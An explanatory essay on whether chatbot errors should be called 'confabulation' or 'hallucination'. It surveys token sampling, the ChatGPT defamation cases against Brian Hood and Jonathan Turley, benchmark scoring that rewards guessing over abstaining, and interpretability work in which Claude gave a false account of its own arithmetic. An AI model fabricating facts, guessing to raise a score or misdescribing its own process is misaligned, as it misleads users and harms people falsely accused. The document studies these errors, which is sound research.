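# Benj Edwards' case for calling chatbot errors "confabulation" instead of "hallucination"

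## The 2023 article and its argument

In April 2023, the technology site Ars Technica published "Why ChatGPT and Bing Chat are so good at making things up" by the journalist Benj Edwards. The article is about chatbots, programs that answer typed questions in fluent prose, and how they sometimes produce false statements that read just like true ones. Such output is usually called "hallucination", but Edwards proposed "confabulation", a term from psychiatry and neurology for a false memory or account that a person gives without intending to deceive. He granted that his word was imperfect too, and philosophers, doctors and programmers have since argued about whether it is any better.

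OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Microsoft's chatbot, Bing Chat, ran on OpenAI's model GPT-4. Both chatbots use a large language model (LLM), a program that engineers train on large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. Edwards bases his choice of the word "confabulation" largely on how that prediction works.

### How a language model produces text

Software first splits text into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words, and turns each into numbers. *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes* (Pantsar and Fabry, 2024) describes training as a process in which the system runs through an enormous number of tokens and learns to rank which token most probably follows a given sequence. Training produces a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, had 175 billion of them. The parameters include no catalogue of papers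 against which the program could check a title.

To answer a question, the program repeats a short loop:

1. It takes in all the text so far, meaning the user's question plus whatever part of the answer already exists.
2. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.
3. It draws one token according to those probabilities.
4. It adds that token to the text and goes back to the start, until the token it draws is a marker that ends the answer.

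The usual conversion from scores to probabilities is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is a setting called the temperature. Take three candidates with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At $T = 1$ they get about 67, 24 and 9 percent. Halving the temperature raises the front-runner to 87 percent, and doubling it lowers the front-runner to 51. ChatGPT does not always take the likeliest token, because, as Pantsar and Fabry explain, a random choice among the likely ones comes closer to the variety of human writing. A side effect is that the same question can get different answers on different days.

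OpenAI also fine-tuned the model on people's judgments of its answers, which made replies that users find helpful and accurate more likely. But the loop stays the same, and no step in it checks whether a sentence is true. The model often produces true sentences because people write a lot of them, so a likely continuation is often correct.

Suppose a user asks for a scholarly paper on beekeeping at lighthouses, and the training text contains no such paper. The probabilities, author and paper in the table below are all invented. For brevity, each token is a whole word, number or bracket, and the table leaves out most of the steps.

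| Text of the answer so far | Likeliest next tokens, with invented probabilities | Token drawn |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing yet) | "One" 0.55; "A" 0.25; "I" 0.10; all others 0.10 | "One" |
| One relevant paper is | "Harris" 0.04; "Smith" 0.04; "Morgan" 0.03; all others 0.89 | "Morgan" |
| One relevant paper is Morgan | opening bracket 0.97; all others 0.03 | opening bracket |
| One relevant paper is Morgan ( | "2008" 0.09; "2011" 0.08; "1998" 0.06; all others 0.77 | "2011" |
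| … Morgan (2011), " | "Beekeeping" 0.35; "The" 0.15; "Bees" 0.12; all others 0.38 | "Bees" |
| … "Bees at the Light," Journal of | "Maritime" 0.40; "Agricultural" 0.20; "Historical" 0.10; all others 0.30 | "Maritime" |

The loop runs a few more times and adds a volume and page numbers, so the user gets a neatly formatted reference to a paper that does not exist.

The probabilities differ a great deal from row to row. The bracket after the surname is nearly certain, because countless references in the training text have one there. The surname and the year are close to random. The four draws that determined this reference's details had a combined probability of roughly 1 in 8,700 (0.03 × 0.08 × 0.12 × 0.40), so a second attempt would almost certainly produce a different author and title. But once the answer had begun with "One relevant paper is", it was very likely to continue with some reference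 of this form. The best chance of avoiding one came at the first token, where "I" might have opened a sentence like "I don't know of any such paper".

If a user asks instead for the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's LLMs, the same loop will very probably give the right answer. So many documents cite "Attention Is All You Need", by Vaswani and colleagues (2017), that once the model starts the title, each next word is far more likely than any alternative.

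### The two words in medicine and computing

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) uses Blom's definition of a hallucination in the medical sense, which is a percept that a waking person has without an appropriate stimulus from outside the body. Hearing a voice in an empty room would be a typical case. Hallucinations can be a symptom of schizophrenia, Parkinson's disease or Alzheimer's disease, but Pantsar and Fabry point out that they are also frequent in people with no diagnosis, for instance after a bereavement.

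Confabulation concerns what a person remembers and tells. Pantsar and Fabry quote a working definition by the philosophers Bortolotti and Cox, in which people confabulate when they make statements or tell stories that are inaccurate or poorly supported by evidence. The speaker believes the story and may keep believing it despite counterarguments. In a narrower sense, confabulation is seeming to remember an event when the memory has no real connection with anything in one's past. The classic cases are patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder that usually follows years of heavy drinking. They tend to confabulate when a doctor asks about their own past or when the right answer would be "I don't know". The latter situation is close to the lighthouse example. Specialists don't agree on a single definition of either "confabulation" or "hallucination", and critics of both metaphors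 later raised this as an objection.

Computing researchers used "hallucination" long before chatbots, at first for output they wanted. Mjolsness (1986), in *Neural Networks, Pattern Recognition, and Fingerprint Hallucination*, described a network that could generate fingerprint-like patterns, with the aim of turning a noisy print into a clean one. Baker and Kanade (1999), in *Hallucinating Faces*, sharpened the small, blurry faces in surveillance pictures. From as few as two or three images, their software made one with 16 to 64 times as many pixels, and they wrote that the additional pixels "are, in effect, hallucinated". Ji and colleagues credit Baker and Kanade with the first use of the term in computer vision, though Mjolsness's title is more than a decade older.

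Later researchers used "hallucination" to describe a kind of error. In image captioning and object detection, it came to mean an object that the software reports but that isn't in the picture. In machine translation, *Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations* (Yan, Meng and Zhou, 2022) defines hallucinations as fluent sentences that are barely related to the source. Ji and colleagues give the example of a Chinese sentence meaning "Michael went to the bookstore on Thursday" being translated as "Jerry didn't go to the bookstore."

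In all of these errors, the output doesn't match a source the program was given, such as the translator's sentence or the captioning program's picture, so the errors can be defined fairly precisely. Chatbot errors often involve no such source. A person who asks ChatGPT for a paper on lighthouses, for example, doesn't supply one. As "hallucination" came to cover any false statement, its meaning loosened. Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, searched 14 databases and collected 333 records that define the term for language models. They found no consistent definition, and hardly any definitions from outside computer science that predate ChatGPT.

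Ji and colleagues kept the word "hallucination" because a hallucination feels like a real perception. Hallucinated text likewise seems to rest on something real, so readers have trouble catching it at first glance. This is a decent reason, but it concerns how the text appears to readers, whereas Edwards based his metaphor on what happens inside the program.

### The complaints of spring 2023

By the time Edwards wrote, false output had begun to harm real people. Members of the public told Brian Hood, the mayor of Hepburn Shire, north of Melbourne, that ChatGPT listed him among those found guilty in a bribery case and stated that he had gone to prison. The case involved Note Printing Australia, a company belonging to the country's central bank. Prakash (2023) reported in *ChatGPT falsely accused a mayor of bribery* that Hood had worked at the company, but that his lawyers said he had alerted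 the authorities to the bribes and was never charged. In late March they gave OpenAI 28 days to correct the error or face what would have been the first known defamation case over ChatGPT's output. Hood later dropped the plan and told the Australian newspaper The Courier that cost was "a huge factor".

In the other case, Eugene Volokh, a law professor at UCLA, asked ChatGPT whether sexual harassment by professors had been a problem at American law schools, and requested at least five examples with quotations from newspapers. One example named Jonathan Turley, a law professor at George Washington University. It placed him at Georgetown University, described a class trip to Alaska, and attributed a quotation supporting the accusation to the Washington Post of March 21, 2018. In *Defamed by ChatGPT*, Turley (2023) wrote that he had never taught at Georgetown or gone to Alaska with students,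 that nobody had ever accused him of harassment, and that the Post had published no such article. While looking into the story, the Post found that Bing Chat repeated the accusation.

The false accusation against Turley arose in the same way as the lighthouse reference, except that the surname filled in was a living man's. Volokh asked for five examples, each with a quotation and a newspaper, and the output had five examples in that format. Turley suspected bias, either in the people who program such systems or in the material that goes into them, and called the most obvious explanation an algorithmic version of "garbage in, garbage out". Bias may well affect whose name appears, but next-token prediction can produce a false accusation even when the training data is accurate. Accurate news reports about other people are enough to make the form of such a report predictable, and random sampling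 can then fill in a name and details that don't belong together.

Hood's case is a little different because the bribery affair was real and he did have a connection with it. If the model filled in a missing detail, that detail was his role in the affair.

The programmer Simon Willison (2023) linked to Edwards' article on his blog on April 7 and mentioned that he had helped review it. He used both terms when he called the article a "deep dive" into "the hallucination/confabulation problem". He thought the problem was getting more attention because of stories like the defamation complaints.

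### The case for "confabulation"

The following account of Edwards' reasoning is based on the passages of his article that Pantsar, Fabry and other philosophers have quoted or summarised.

Edwards took his idea of confabulation from human psychology, and cited a 2017 review of the neurological research by Brown and colleagues. Someone's memory has a gap, and the brain "convincingly fills in the rest" without any intention to deceive. He then turned to ChatGPT, and told readers that the key to its confabulations was its role as a "prediction machine". When ChatGPT confabulates, he wrote, it is reaching for information or analysis that its data set does not contain, and filling in the blanks with "plausible-sounding words". (Even here the program "reaches", like a person at a shelf. The habit is hard to break.)

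Two of his premises are about the machine:

- ChatGPT works by predicting text, and where its data hold no answer it produces plausible words anyway.
- ChatGPT does not work like a human brain, but "a creative gap-filling principle" operates in it too.

Three more are about people, and about what words do to them:

- "Hallucination" makes a language model sound human.
- It lets the makers "blame the AI model for faulty outputs" when they ought to take responsibility themselves.
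- Some metaphor is still worth having. The quoted passages don't argue for this one, but Edwards needs it, since otherwise the remedy for a bad metaphor would be plain words like "error" or "falsehood".

From these he concluded that "confabulation", although "similarly imperfect", is a better metaphor than "hallucination".

Researchers can test the claims about the machine by experiment, for example by checking whether false answers cluster where the training data are thin, and later work has complicated that picture. The claims about people would need studies of readers, or a record of what companies have said when their products went wrong, but their support here is mostly argument. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the tendency to attribute human traits to these systems, describes the same risk as Edwards, that mental vocabulary can lead users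 to take generated text as evidence of perception, belief or understanding. It also warns that the alternatives to "hallucination" bring unwanted metaphorical associations of their own. OpenAI conceded part of the point but kept using the term. In a footnote to its technical report on GPT-4, which Pantsar and Fabry quote, the company acknowledged that "hallucination" might suggest human traits and give people wrong ideas about how the model learns.

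Edwards has to show that "confabulation" is a better word than "hallucination", so a fault that both words share can't help his case. Both words describe something that happens to human minds, so both make a model sound human, though "confabulation" perhaps does so a bit less because fewer people know the word. A company could say "the model confabulated" as easily as "the model hallucinated", and shift just as much blame. The lack of any intent to deceive is a good reason not to call ChatGPT's output lying, but it doesn't favor "confabulation", because a person who hallucinates isn't trying to deceive anyone either.

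The remaining argument for "confabulation" is that the processes resemble each other, and here Edwards has a real advantage. A hallucination is an experience that a person may never mention. A confabulation is typically something a person tells, often in reply to a question, and it tends to be coherent and confident. ChatGPT's false answers look much more like that. The resemblance has limits, since a patient who confabulates believes the story and has a real past that the story gets wrong. Still, "confabulation" draws attention to how the text was produced, whereas "hallucination" suggests a sense organ that the program doesn't have. The argument therefore depends mostly on the premise that chatbots fill gaps, which is a claim about how the machine works. If chatbots turned out to make most of their errors where there is no gap to fill, Edwards would have little reason left to prefer his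 word.

Edwards was not the first to use "confabulation" for language models. On February 11, 2023, the blog post *ChatGPT confabulates, an example* (2023) treated "confabulates", "makes stuff up" and "hallucinates" as synonyms. An April 6 essay in the magazine Undark (2023) came close to Edwards' reasoning when it argued that "confabulation" better describes what goes wrong, because the model is covering gaps in its training data. The essay then objected that both "confabulation" and "hallucination" wrongly imply a malfunction.

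The blog post *LLMs Confabulate, Just Like Us* used the word differently. Its author thought that human brains constantly confabulate, filling in blanks with whatever seems to make the most sense, while a supervisory function checks the results against reality. To the author, an LLM looked much like the same process without the supervisor. The author therefore used "confabulation" for how the models always worked and kept "hallucination" for wrong output. The lighthouse example gives this view some support, because the same loop that invented Morgan's paper also retrieves a famous paper correctly. Edwards wrote of what happens "when ChatGPT confabulates", which implies that it sometimes does something else. If the blogger was right, true answers are confabulations too, so the word can't be used to distinguish them from false ones.

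## Whether chatbot errors are gap-filling

Edwards' preference for "confabulation" depends on the claim that a chatbot makes things up where its training data hold no answer. Birthdays are a good test case because they can't be worked out from other facts about a person. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the LLM DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of their lead author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01", with the day first. All three were wrong, as his birthday is in autumn.

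The program very likely had a gap in its information, but the gap alone doesn't explain the false dates. The program could have printed "I don't know", and the instructions came close to suggesting that. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, wanted to explain why missing information leads to a false answer, and they found causes in both main stages of training.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

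In pretraining, engineers fit a model to a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this produces errors even if every sentence in the text is true. Their proof compares writing statements with an easier task, which is sorting statements into valid and invalid ones when half of them are random errors. Any language model can do the sorting: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. The two tasks are then related by

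$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's output that is wrong, $\text{err}_{\text{sort}}$ is the share of statements it sorts wrongly, and $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements. The last term, $\delta$, measures how badly the model's probabilities match the real frequencies, and pretraining tends to make it small. For birthdays $|V|/|E|$ is small too, because each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one. A model with no information about a group of birthdays can sort them no better than a coin toss, so $\text{err}_{\text{sort}}$ is about one half. By the formula, nearly all the birthdays it writes for that group will be wrong.

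To estimate how many facts are missing in this way, the researchers use a method from Alan Turing. The share of facts that appear exactly once in a sample indicates how much does not appear at all. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong right after pretraining. Einstein's birthday appears many times, and models seldom get it wrong.

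So far this supports Edwards, but the proof holds for any model fit to the statistics of text, whether or not it works one token at a time. Kalai and colleagues think the "autocomplete" view explains no more than does the fact that people speak one word at a time. If they are right, next-token prediction matters less to made-up answers than Edwards supposed.

The second cause is grading. After pretraining, developers refine a model and compare it with its rivals on standard tests called benchmarks. Most of these award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a benchmark asked for the birthdays of 1,000 strangers, a model that always abstained would score 0. A model that picked dates at random would have a 1/365 chance of being right on each question, so it would rank higher, with roughly 3 points, despite making about 997 false statements.

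Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit at all for "I don't know". Their remedy is to print a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$. "I don't know" still scores 0, so it becomes the better choice whenever the model's chance of being right is below the threshold.

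| Threshold in the question | Deduction for a wrong answer | Expected score of a random birthday | Expected score of an answer with an 80% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.003 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.99 | 0.60 |
| 75% | 3 | −2.99 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 9 | −8.97 | −1.00 |

(The paper prints a deduction of 2 for the 75 percent threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

The arithmetic is hard to dispute. It is less certain that grading is the main reason false answers survive in finished chatbots, because the evidence consists of proofs and a survey of benchmarks, and no model was trained under the new scoring. Still, the argument shows that the gap-filling account doesn't explain why a chatbot fills a gap instead of admitting it. Kalai and colleagues point out that anyone could build a system that never makes things up, using a database of questions and answers, a calculator,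 and the reply "I don't know" for everything else. That system would have enormous gaps but wouldn't fill them.

### A refusal that switches off

Chatbots do sometimes decline to answer, and Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how this works in one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers looked inside the network for "features", which are patterns of activity that correspond to recognizable concepts, and traced how some features strengthen or suppress others. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it had no record of him. For Michael Jordan it answered basketball. The difference came about as follows:

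1. A question from a user activates a group of "can't answer" features, so declining is the default.
2. A familiar name, such as Jordan's, activates "known entity" features.
3. Those features suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model gives an answer.

Batkin's name did not trigger the second step, so the model still refused to answer. To test this explanation, the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features while asking about Batkin, and the model then answered quite consistently that he plays chess.

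The same thing can happen without any interference. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. His name had activated some of the "known entity" features, though more weakly than Jordan's, and when the researchers weakened them enough, the model declined to answer. Anthropic writes that after such a misfire the model "proceeds to confabulate", using the same term as Edwards.

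This is good evidence that gap-filling happens, but it places the fault in the refusal mechanism rather than in the gap. The model had no list of Karpathy's papers and no record of Batkin's sport, but it made up an answer only about Karpathy. The refusal mechanism responds to whether the subject is familiar, which is usually a decent guide to whether an answer will be true but sometimes misleads. If other models work similarly, half-familiar subjects may be riskier to ask about than completely obscure ones.

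It is unclear how far the finding extends. Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts. The researchers also had to push features well beyond their normal levels to get interesting effects. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan.

### Measuring whether answers vary

Like the lighthouse reference, DeepSeek-V3's answers about the birthday also changed from one attempt to the next. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) turned this variation into a test in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They define confabulations as claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, where "arbitrary" means that the answer depends on irrelevant details such as the random numbers used in sampling. In their example, a model asked what the drug sotorasib targets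 sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong, although the instructions were identical.

Simply counting different wordings would not work, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. The method therefore has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times. The researchers used ten samples.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers go into one group if each implies the other in the context of the question, and a second language model makes that judgment.
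3. Compute the entropy, a standard measure of spread, over the groups.

The formula is

$$SE = -\sum_c P(c)\,\ln P(c)$$

where $P(c)$ is the probability that an answer falls in group $c$. When the model's own probabilities are unavailable, the share of samples in each group will do.

If five of ten answers name KRAS G12C and five name G12D, each group has probability 0.5, so the semantic entropy is $-(0.5 \ln 0.5 + 0.5 \ln 0.5)$, or about 0.69. If all ten answers have the same meaning, it is $-1 \ln 1$, or 0. Ten answers with ten different meanings give about 2.30, the maximum for ten samples. A high figure is a warning about the question, but it doesn't show which answer, if any, is right.

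Entropy can be low even when the answers are wrong. If a model has thoroughly learned a myth from its training text, such as the claim that people use only ten percent of their brains, ten samples would all repeat it. The entropy would then be 0, as it would be for ten correct answers. Farquhar and colleagues accept this, and they exclude consistent errors learned from bad data from their definition of confabulation, along with systematic failures of reasoning, because they think such errors have different causes.

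The researchers tested semantic entropy on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using questions from five collections covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, real Google searches and school arithmetic. They scored each method by the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer would get a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a useless detector would score 0.5 and a perfect one 1. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and collection, semantic entropy scored 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed without grouping by meaning, 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer is true, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal activity.

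The researchers also had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who had a Wikipedia page but little else about them online. They split the text into 150 factual claims, turned each claim into questions, and sampled new answers. The method again beat the alternatives they tried.

These tests counted every wrong answer, including consistent ones that semantic entropy can't detect. Since semantic entropy still did best, Farquhar and colleagues concluded that confabulations were a principal kind of error. That may have been true of those models on those questions. But the researchers withheld the reference passages that came with some of the questions, partly to induce confabulations, so their results can't show how common such errors are in ordinary use.

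The grouping step has weaknesses. In one of the original examples, the method treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers to when a television service launched, and wrongly flagged a confabulation. Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, object that the groups can also depend on the order in which the software compares the answers. In their version, an answer can belong partly to several groups, and an adjustable form of entropy sets how much weight rare answers get. They report steadier estimates, especially with few samples. But better grouping doesn't help with the brain myth, because the answers to that question don't vary.

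### Rival technical definitions

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use "confabulation" for errors that persist. They take a question that a model has answered wrongly and vary the wording, the instructions and the sampling settings without adding hints. If any variation produces the right answer, they call the original error a "semantic illusion". The name comes from a psychology question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many people reply "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. If no variation produces the right answer but at least one reply expresses uncertainty, the case doesn't count as a hallucination. They call the error a confabulation only if every reply is wrong and confident.

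Yarin Gal of Oxford is a co-author of both this paper and the one on semantic entropy, yet the newer paper doesn't cite the older. Their definitions overlap in one case and conflict in others:

| Result of repeating and rephrasing the question | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Different answers, all wrong and confident | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| Different answers to the same wording, some of them right | Confabulation, when the answer is wrong | Semantic illusion, if the first answer was wrong |
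| The same wrong answer every time | Another kind of error | Confabulation |

The three birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave would belong in the top row if further attempts produced similar results. The sotorasib error, the standard example of a confabulation in 2024, could not count as one under the 2026 definition, because the model sometimes answers correctly. The reverse is true of the brain myth.

Both groups link their definition to missing knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a model without the relevant knowledge has nothing to keep its answers consistent. Kim and colleagues argue that if a model fails under every wording, it probably never stored the fact or can't retrieve it. Both arguments are plausible, but a model that gets sotorasib right half the time has evidently learned something about it, which is awkward for the first. The second has trouble with a model that always repeats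 the brain myth, because that model has learned a falsehood and isn't missing anything.

Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2025), in *ReFACT*, use "confabulation" more loosely, for any scientific text that is fluent, plausible and false. They made their examples by taking good answers from Reddit's science forum and having a language model reverse a claim or swap a term, such as "RNA" for "DNA". The model introduced these errors deliberately, so it wasn't filling a gap. By contrast, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* builds on earlier theory that doesn't consider whether statements are true. As *Innovation* (2026) explains, a "fact" in that theory is whatever belongs to the source of the training documents. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore be hallucinating if it produced a true sentence missing from Wikipedia, but not if it repeated a false one found there.

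Kim and colleagues applied their definition to trivia questions, using two fairly small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They used up to 30 paraphrases of each question and five sampling settings. When the instructions asked only for an answer, 62 percent of the errors were semantic illusions, 36 percent were confabulations, and 2 percent involved expressed uncertainty. When the researchers added one instruction that allowed "I don't know", confabulations fell to 4 percent and expressed uncertainty rose to 32 percent.

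The drop fits the argument about incentives well. When the instructions allowed these models to express doubt, they did so at least once on most of the questions they had persistently gotten wrong. The 62 percent is a problem for Edwards, because it suggests that the right answer was usually somewhere in the model. But an error counts as a semantic illusion if the model gives even one right answer, which can happen by chance. Someone who picked dates at random 150 times would hit a given birthday at least once about a third of the time. Luck is still unlikely to explain most of the result, since in the typical semantic illusion between 13 and 17 percent of the variants produced the right answer. The percentages don't describe chatbot errors in general, however, because the researchers assembled the question set for the study.

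Kim and colleagues also tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. The correction methods that rely on signs of uncertainty fixed about 30 percent of the semantic illusions they detected and 4 percent of the confabulations. Methods that bring in outside information fixed about 20 percent of confabulations, which is better but surprisingly low if a missing fact is the only cause. They suggest that the added information often wasn't what the model lacked.

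The researchers argue that this difference doesn't follow from defining a confabulation as an error that rephrasing can't fix. They say that the methods received only the original question, and that the difference also appeared with methods that don't rephrase anything.

Once "I don't know" was an option, the detectors based on uncertainty missed half of the remaining confabulations, up from about a third. Signals from inside the network worked better on confabulations than anything in the wording of the answers, as one would expect if the text contains no sign of doubt.

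### Where the account fits

Gap-filling describes errors about rare and arbitrary facts very well. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, each gave a different title, year and university (Carnegie Mellon, Harvard and MIT). All the titles and years were wrong. The lighthouse reference is the same kind of error.

The account also fits a case from Anthropic's research, in which Claude added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of its last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, it described carrying the 1, the method taught in school. The training text contains many explanations like that and presumably none of the network's own method, so the model gave the usual human one. A false account of what one did is close to what doctors mean by confabulation, and closer than a wrong birthday is.

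Semantic illusions fit the gap-filling account less well. Edwards wrote of information that the data set does not contain, but here the model can produce the information when someone words the question differently. One could call this a gap in retrieval, though that is a different claim from his. The remedy also differs, since a user might only need to rephrase the question, while missing information would require a search or more training.

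Learned misconceptions aren't gap-filling at all, because a model that repeats the brain myth is accurately reproducing a claim from its training text. Developers can still reduce such errors in later training.

A chatbot that miscounts letters isn't missing a fact either. In 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3, although the question contained everything needed for the right answer. The model probably erred because it receives the word as a few tokens, such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", instead of as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly answered 1. Edwards did mention missing "analysis" as well as missing information, and that could be stretched to cover the miscounted letters. But if missing analysis counts as a gap, almost any mistake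 would qualify, and the gap-filling claim would no longer explain much.

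## Supporters, critics and rival words

Gap-filling explains only some chatbot errors, so "confabulation" needs other advantages if it is to replace "hallucination". The doctors Smith, Greaves and Panch suggest one in *Hallucination or Confabulation* (2023). They object that hallucinating means perceiving something, and that there is no evidence that an LLM consciously perceives anything. They think "confabulation" implies neither perception nor consciousness, and that it fits the way a model builds an answer from learned patterns and context. They concede that the word is less evocative and that fewer people understand it, which is a real drawback because Edwards wanted a metaphor for the general public.

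The point about consciousness is only half right, because "confabulation" doesn't suggest false sights or sounds but still suggests a person who believes the story. Smith and colleagues link confabulation to patients who are unaware of their own deficits.

A faculty member at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, made a narrower argument that needs no view about consciousness. According to *Confabulating instead of hallucinating in ChatGPT and generative AI errors* (2023), the errors don't come from misperceiving the user's prompt. In the lighthouse example, the program received the request intact and the error arose in the answer. Letter counting is an exception. The argument is a good reason to prefer a word for producing something over a word for perceiving something, but "fabrication" would work just as well.

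Smith and colleagues also want the metaphor to guide AI development. They associate confabulation with damage to the brain's right hemisphere, which lets the more literal and overconfident left hemisphere dominate. They compare current LLMs to that unchecked left hemisphere, and give the role of the right hemisphere to a doctor who reviews the output. They deny that they want to make LLMs seem human, and hope that accurate terms will help "build trust and drive adoption". The advice to keep a doctor involved is sensible without the comparison, which could lead readers to think of a chatbot as a brain hemisphere.

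### People confabulate too

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, likes comparing chatbot errors to human ones. In a talk in Toronto, he said that hallucinations, "or confabulations", are "exactly what people do". His example of a human confabulation was the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's view that LLMs have a limited understanding of language. Marcus published the transcript in *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton's weakest argument*.

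People do misremember in this way. De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist*, give the example of eyewitnesses who "remember" broken glass after someone asks how fast the cars were going when they smashed into each other. People can understand plenty and still confabulate, so a chatbot's confabulation doesn't settle whether it understands anything. Marcus replied that human errors are very different.

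Hinton's reason for using "confabulation" conflicts with Edwards'. Edwards complained that "hallucination" makes a language model sound human, whereas Hinton uses "confabulation" to stress how human the model is. If the word leads readers to agree with Hinton, it defeats part of Edwards' purpose in choosing it.

De Boer and colleagues also prefer "confabulation" for chatbot errors, but they base the comparison on behavior. Patients and chatbots both fill gaps with coherent stories, and leading questions make both less reliable. A prompt such as "Explain why vaccines cause autism" makes a false answer more likely, much as the word "smashed" in a question can produce a false memory. They write that the mechanisms are fundamentally different. Human confabulation occurs in a conscious person whose memory, and the checks on it, have failed, while an LLM has no personal memories and simply continues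 text. They reserve "hallucination" for speech-recognition programs such as OpenAI's Whisper, which sometimes transcribes words that nobody spoke, especially in noisy or silent recordings.

The narrower claim that the errors look like confabulations is easier to defend than Edwards' version, because it depends less on whether a false answer came from a missing fact or from a refusal mechanism that misfired. De Boer and colleagues exclude errors that a chatbot repeats from its training data, because the model is then "simply misinformed". In their abstract, they are less cautious than in the rest of the paper and also hope to find "shared computational principles" behind human and machine errors.

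### "ChatGPT will lie to you"

On the day he linked to Edwards' article, Willison (2023) argued in *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them* that the debate over terms was a distraction. He agreed that LLMs have no intentions and called them "fancy matrix arithmetic". But he thought science fiction had taught people to expect an all-knowing computer that cannot lie, and he wanted new users to lose that idea quickly. He contrasted "ChatGPT will lie to you" with a deliberately tedious message explaining why "lying", "hallucination" and "confabulation" are each too human. He thought false answers were doing the most direct harm, so warning people about them should come before convincing them that chatbots aren't sentient.

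The contrast is a little unfair, because the alternative needn't be tedious. "ChatGPT makes things up" is just as short, and Edwards' headline already said nearly that. It also doesn't suggest that the program knows the truth and hides it. People expect a liar to have a motive, so users who are told that ChatGPT lies might be on their guard when they ask it about OpenAI and relax when they ask it about beekeeping. Willison's main point still holds, though, because most users will never read a discussion of psychiatric terms, and a warning has to work for them too.

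### Bullshit

Bergstrom and Ogbunu (2023) considered "confabulation" in their April Undark essay, *ChatGPT Isn't Hallucinating, It's Bullshitting*, but proposed "bullshit" instead, in the sense used by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. For Frankfurt, a liar pays attention to the truth to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true. A typical case is a student who hasn't done the reading but tries to sound knowledgeable.

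Three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, developed the idea in 2024. They accept Edwards' complaints about "hallucination". In Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, they contrast chatbots with Macbeth, who sees a dagger that isn't there. Macbeth's eyesight normally shows him the world as it is, so the dagger is a lapse. They argue that a chatbot never tries to represent the world, so a false answer is not a lapse of that kind.

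Their case against "confabulation" is similar. The program predicts the next token whether the answer is true or false, but the word suggests that something exceptional happens when an answer is false, as if the program remembered most facts and filled in only the missing ones. They also think the word wrongly implies that ChatGPT is generally trying to convey accurate information. And like "hallucination", it comes from human psychology.

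Hicks and his co-authors distinguish two kinds of bullshit. Hard bullshit is meant to mislead the audience about the speaker's agenda, while soft bullshit requires only indifference to the truth. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind. If it has no intentions, it can't intend to tell the truth. If it has intentions, its design suggests that it aims to produce convincing text, not accurate text. They admit that a rock doesn't care about the truth either, but reply that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces sentences that look like claims. More tentatively, they argue that ChatGPT's function of imitating a human speaker could count as an intention to mislead, which would make its output hard bullshit.

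Pantsar and Fabry reply that even the definition of soft bullshit assumes a speaker with an agenda, which ChatGPT doesn't have. They think the argument for hard bullshit shows only that people may find it useful to describe a program as if it had intentions, not that it has any. The developers do have intentions, but Pantsar and Fabry see no evidence that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to deceive users about its purpose.

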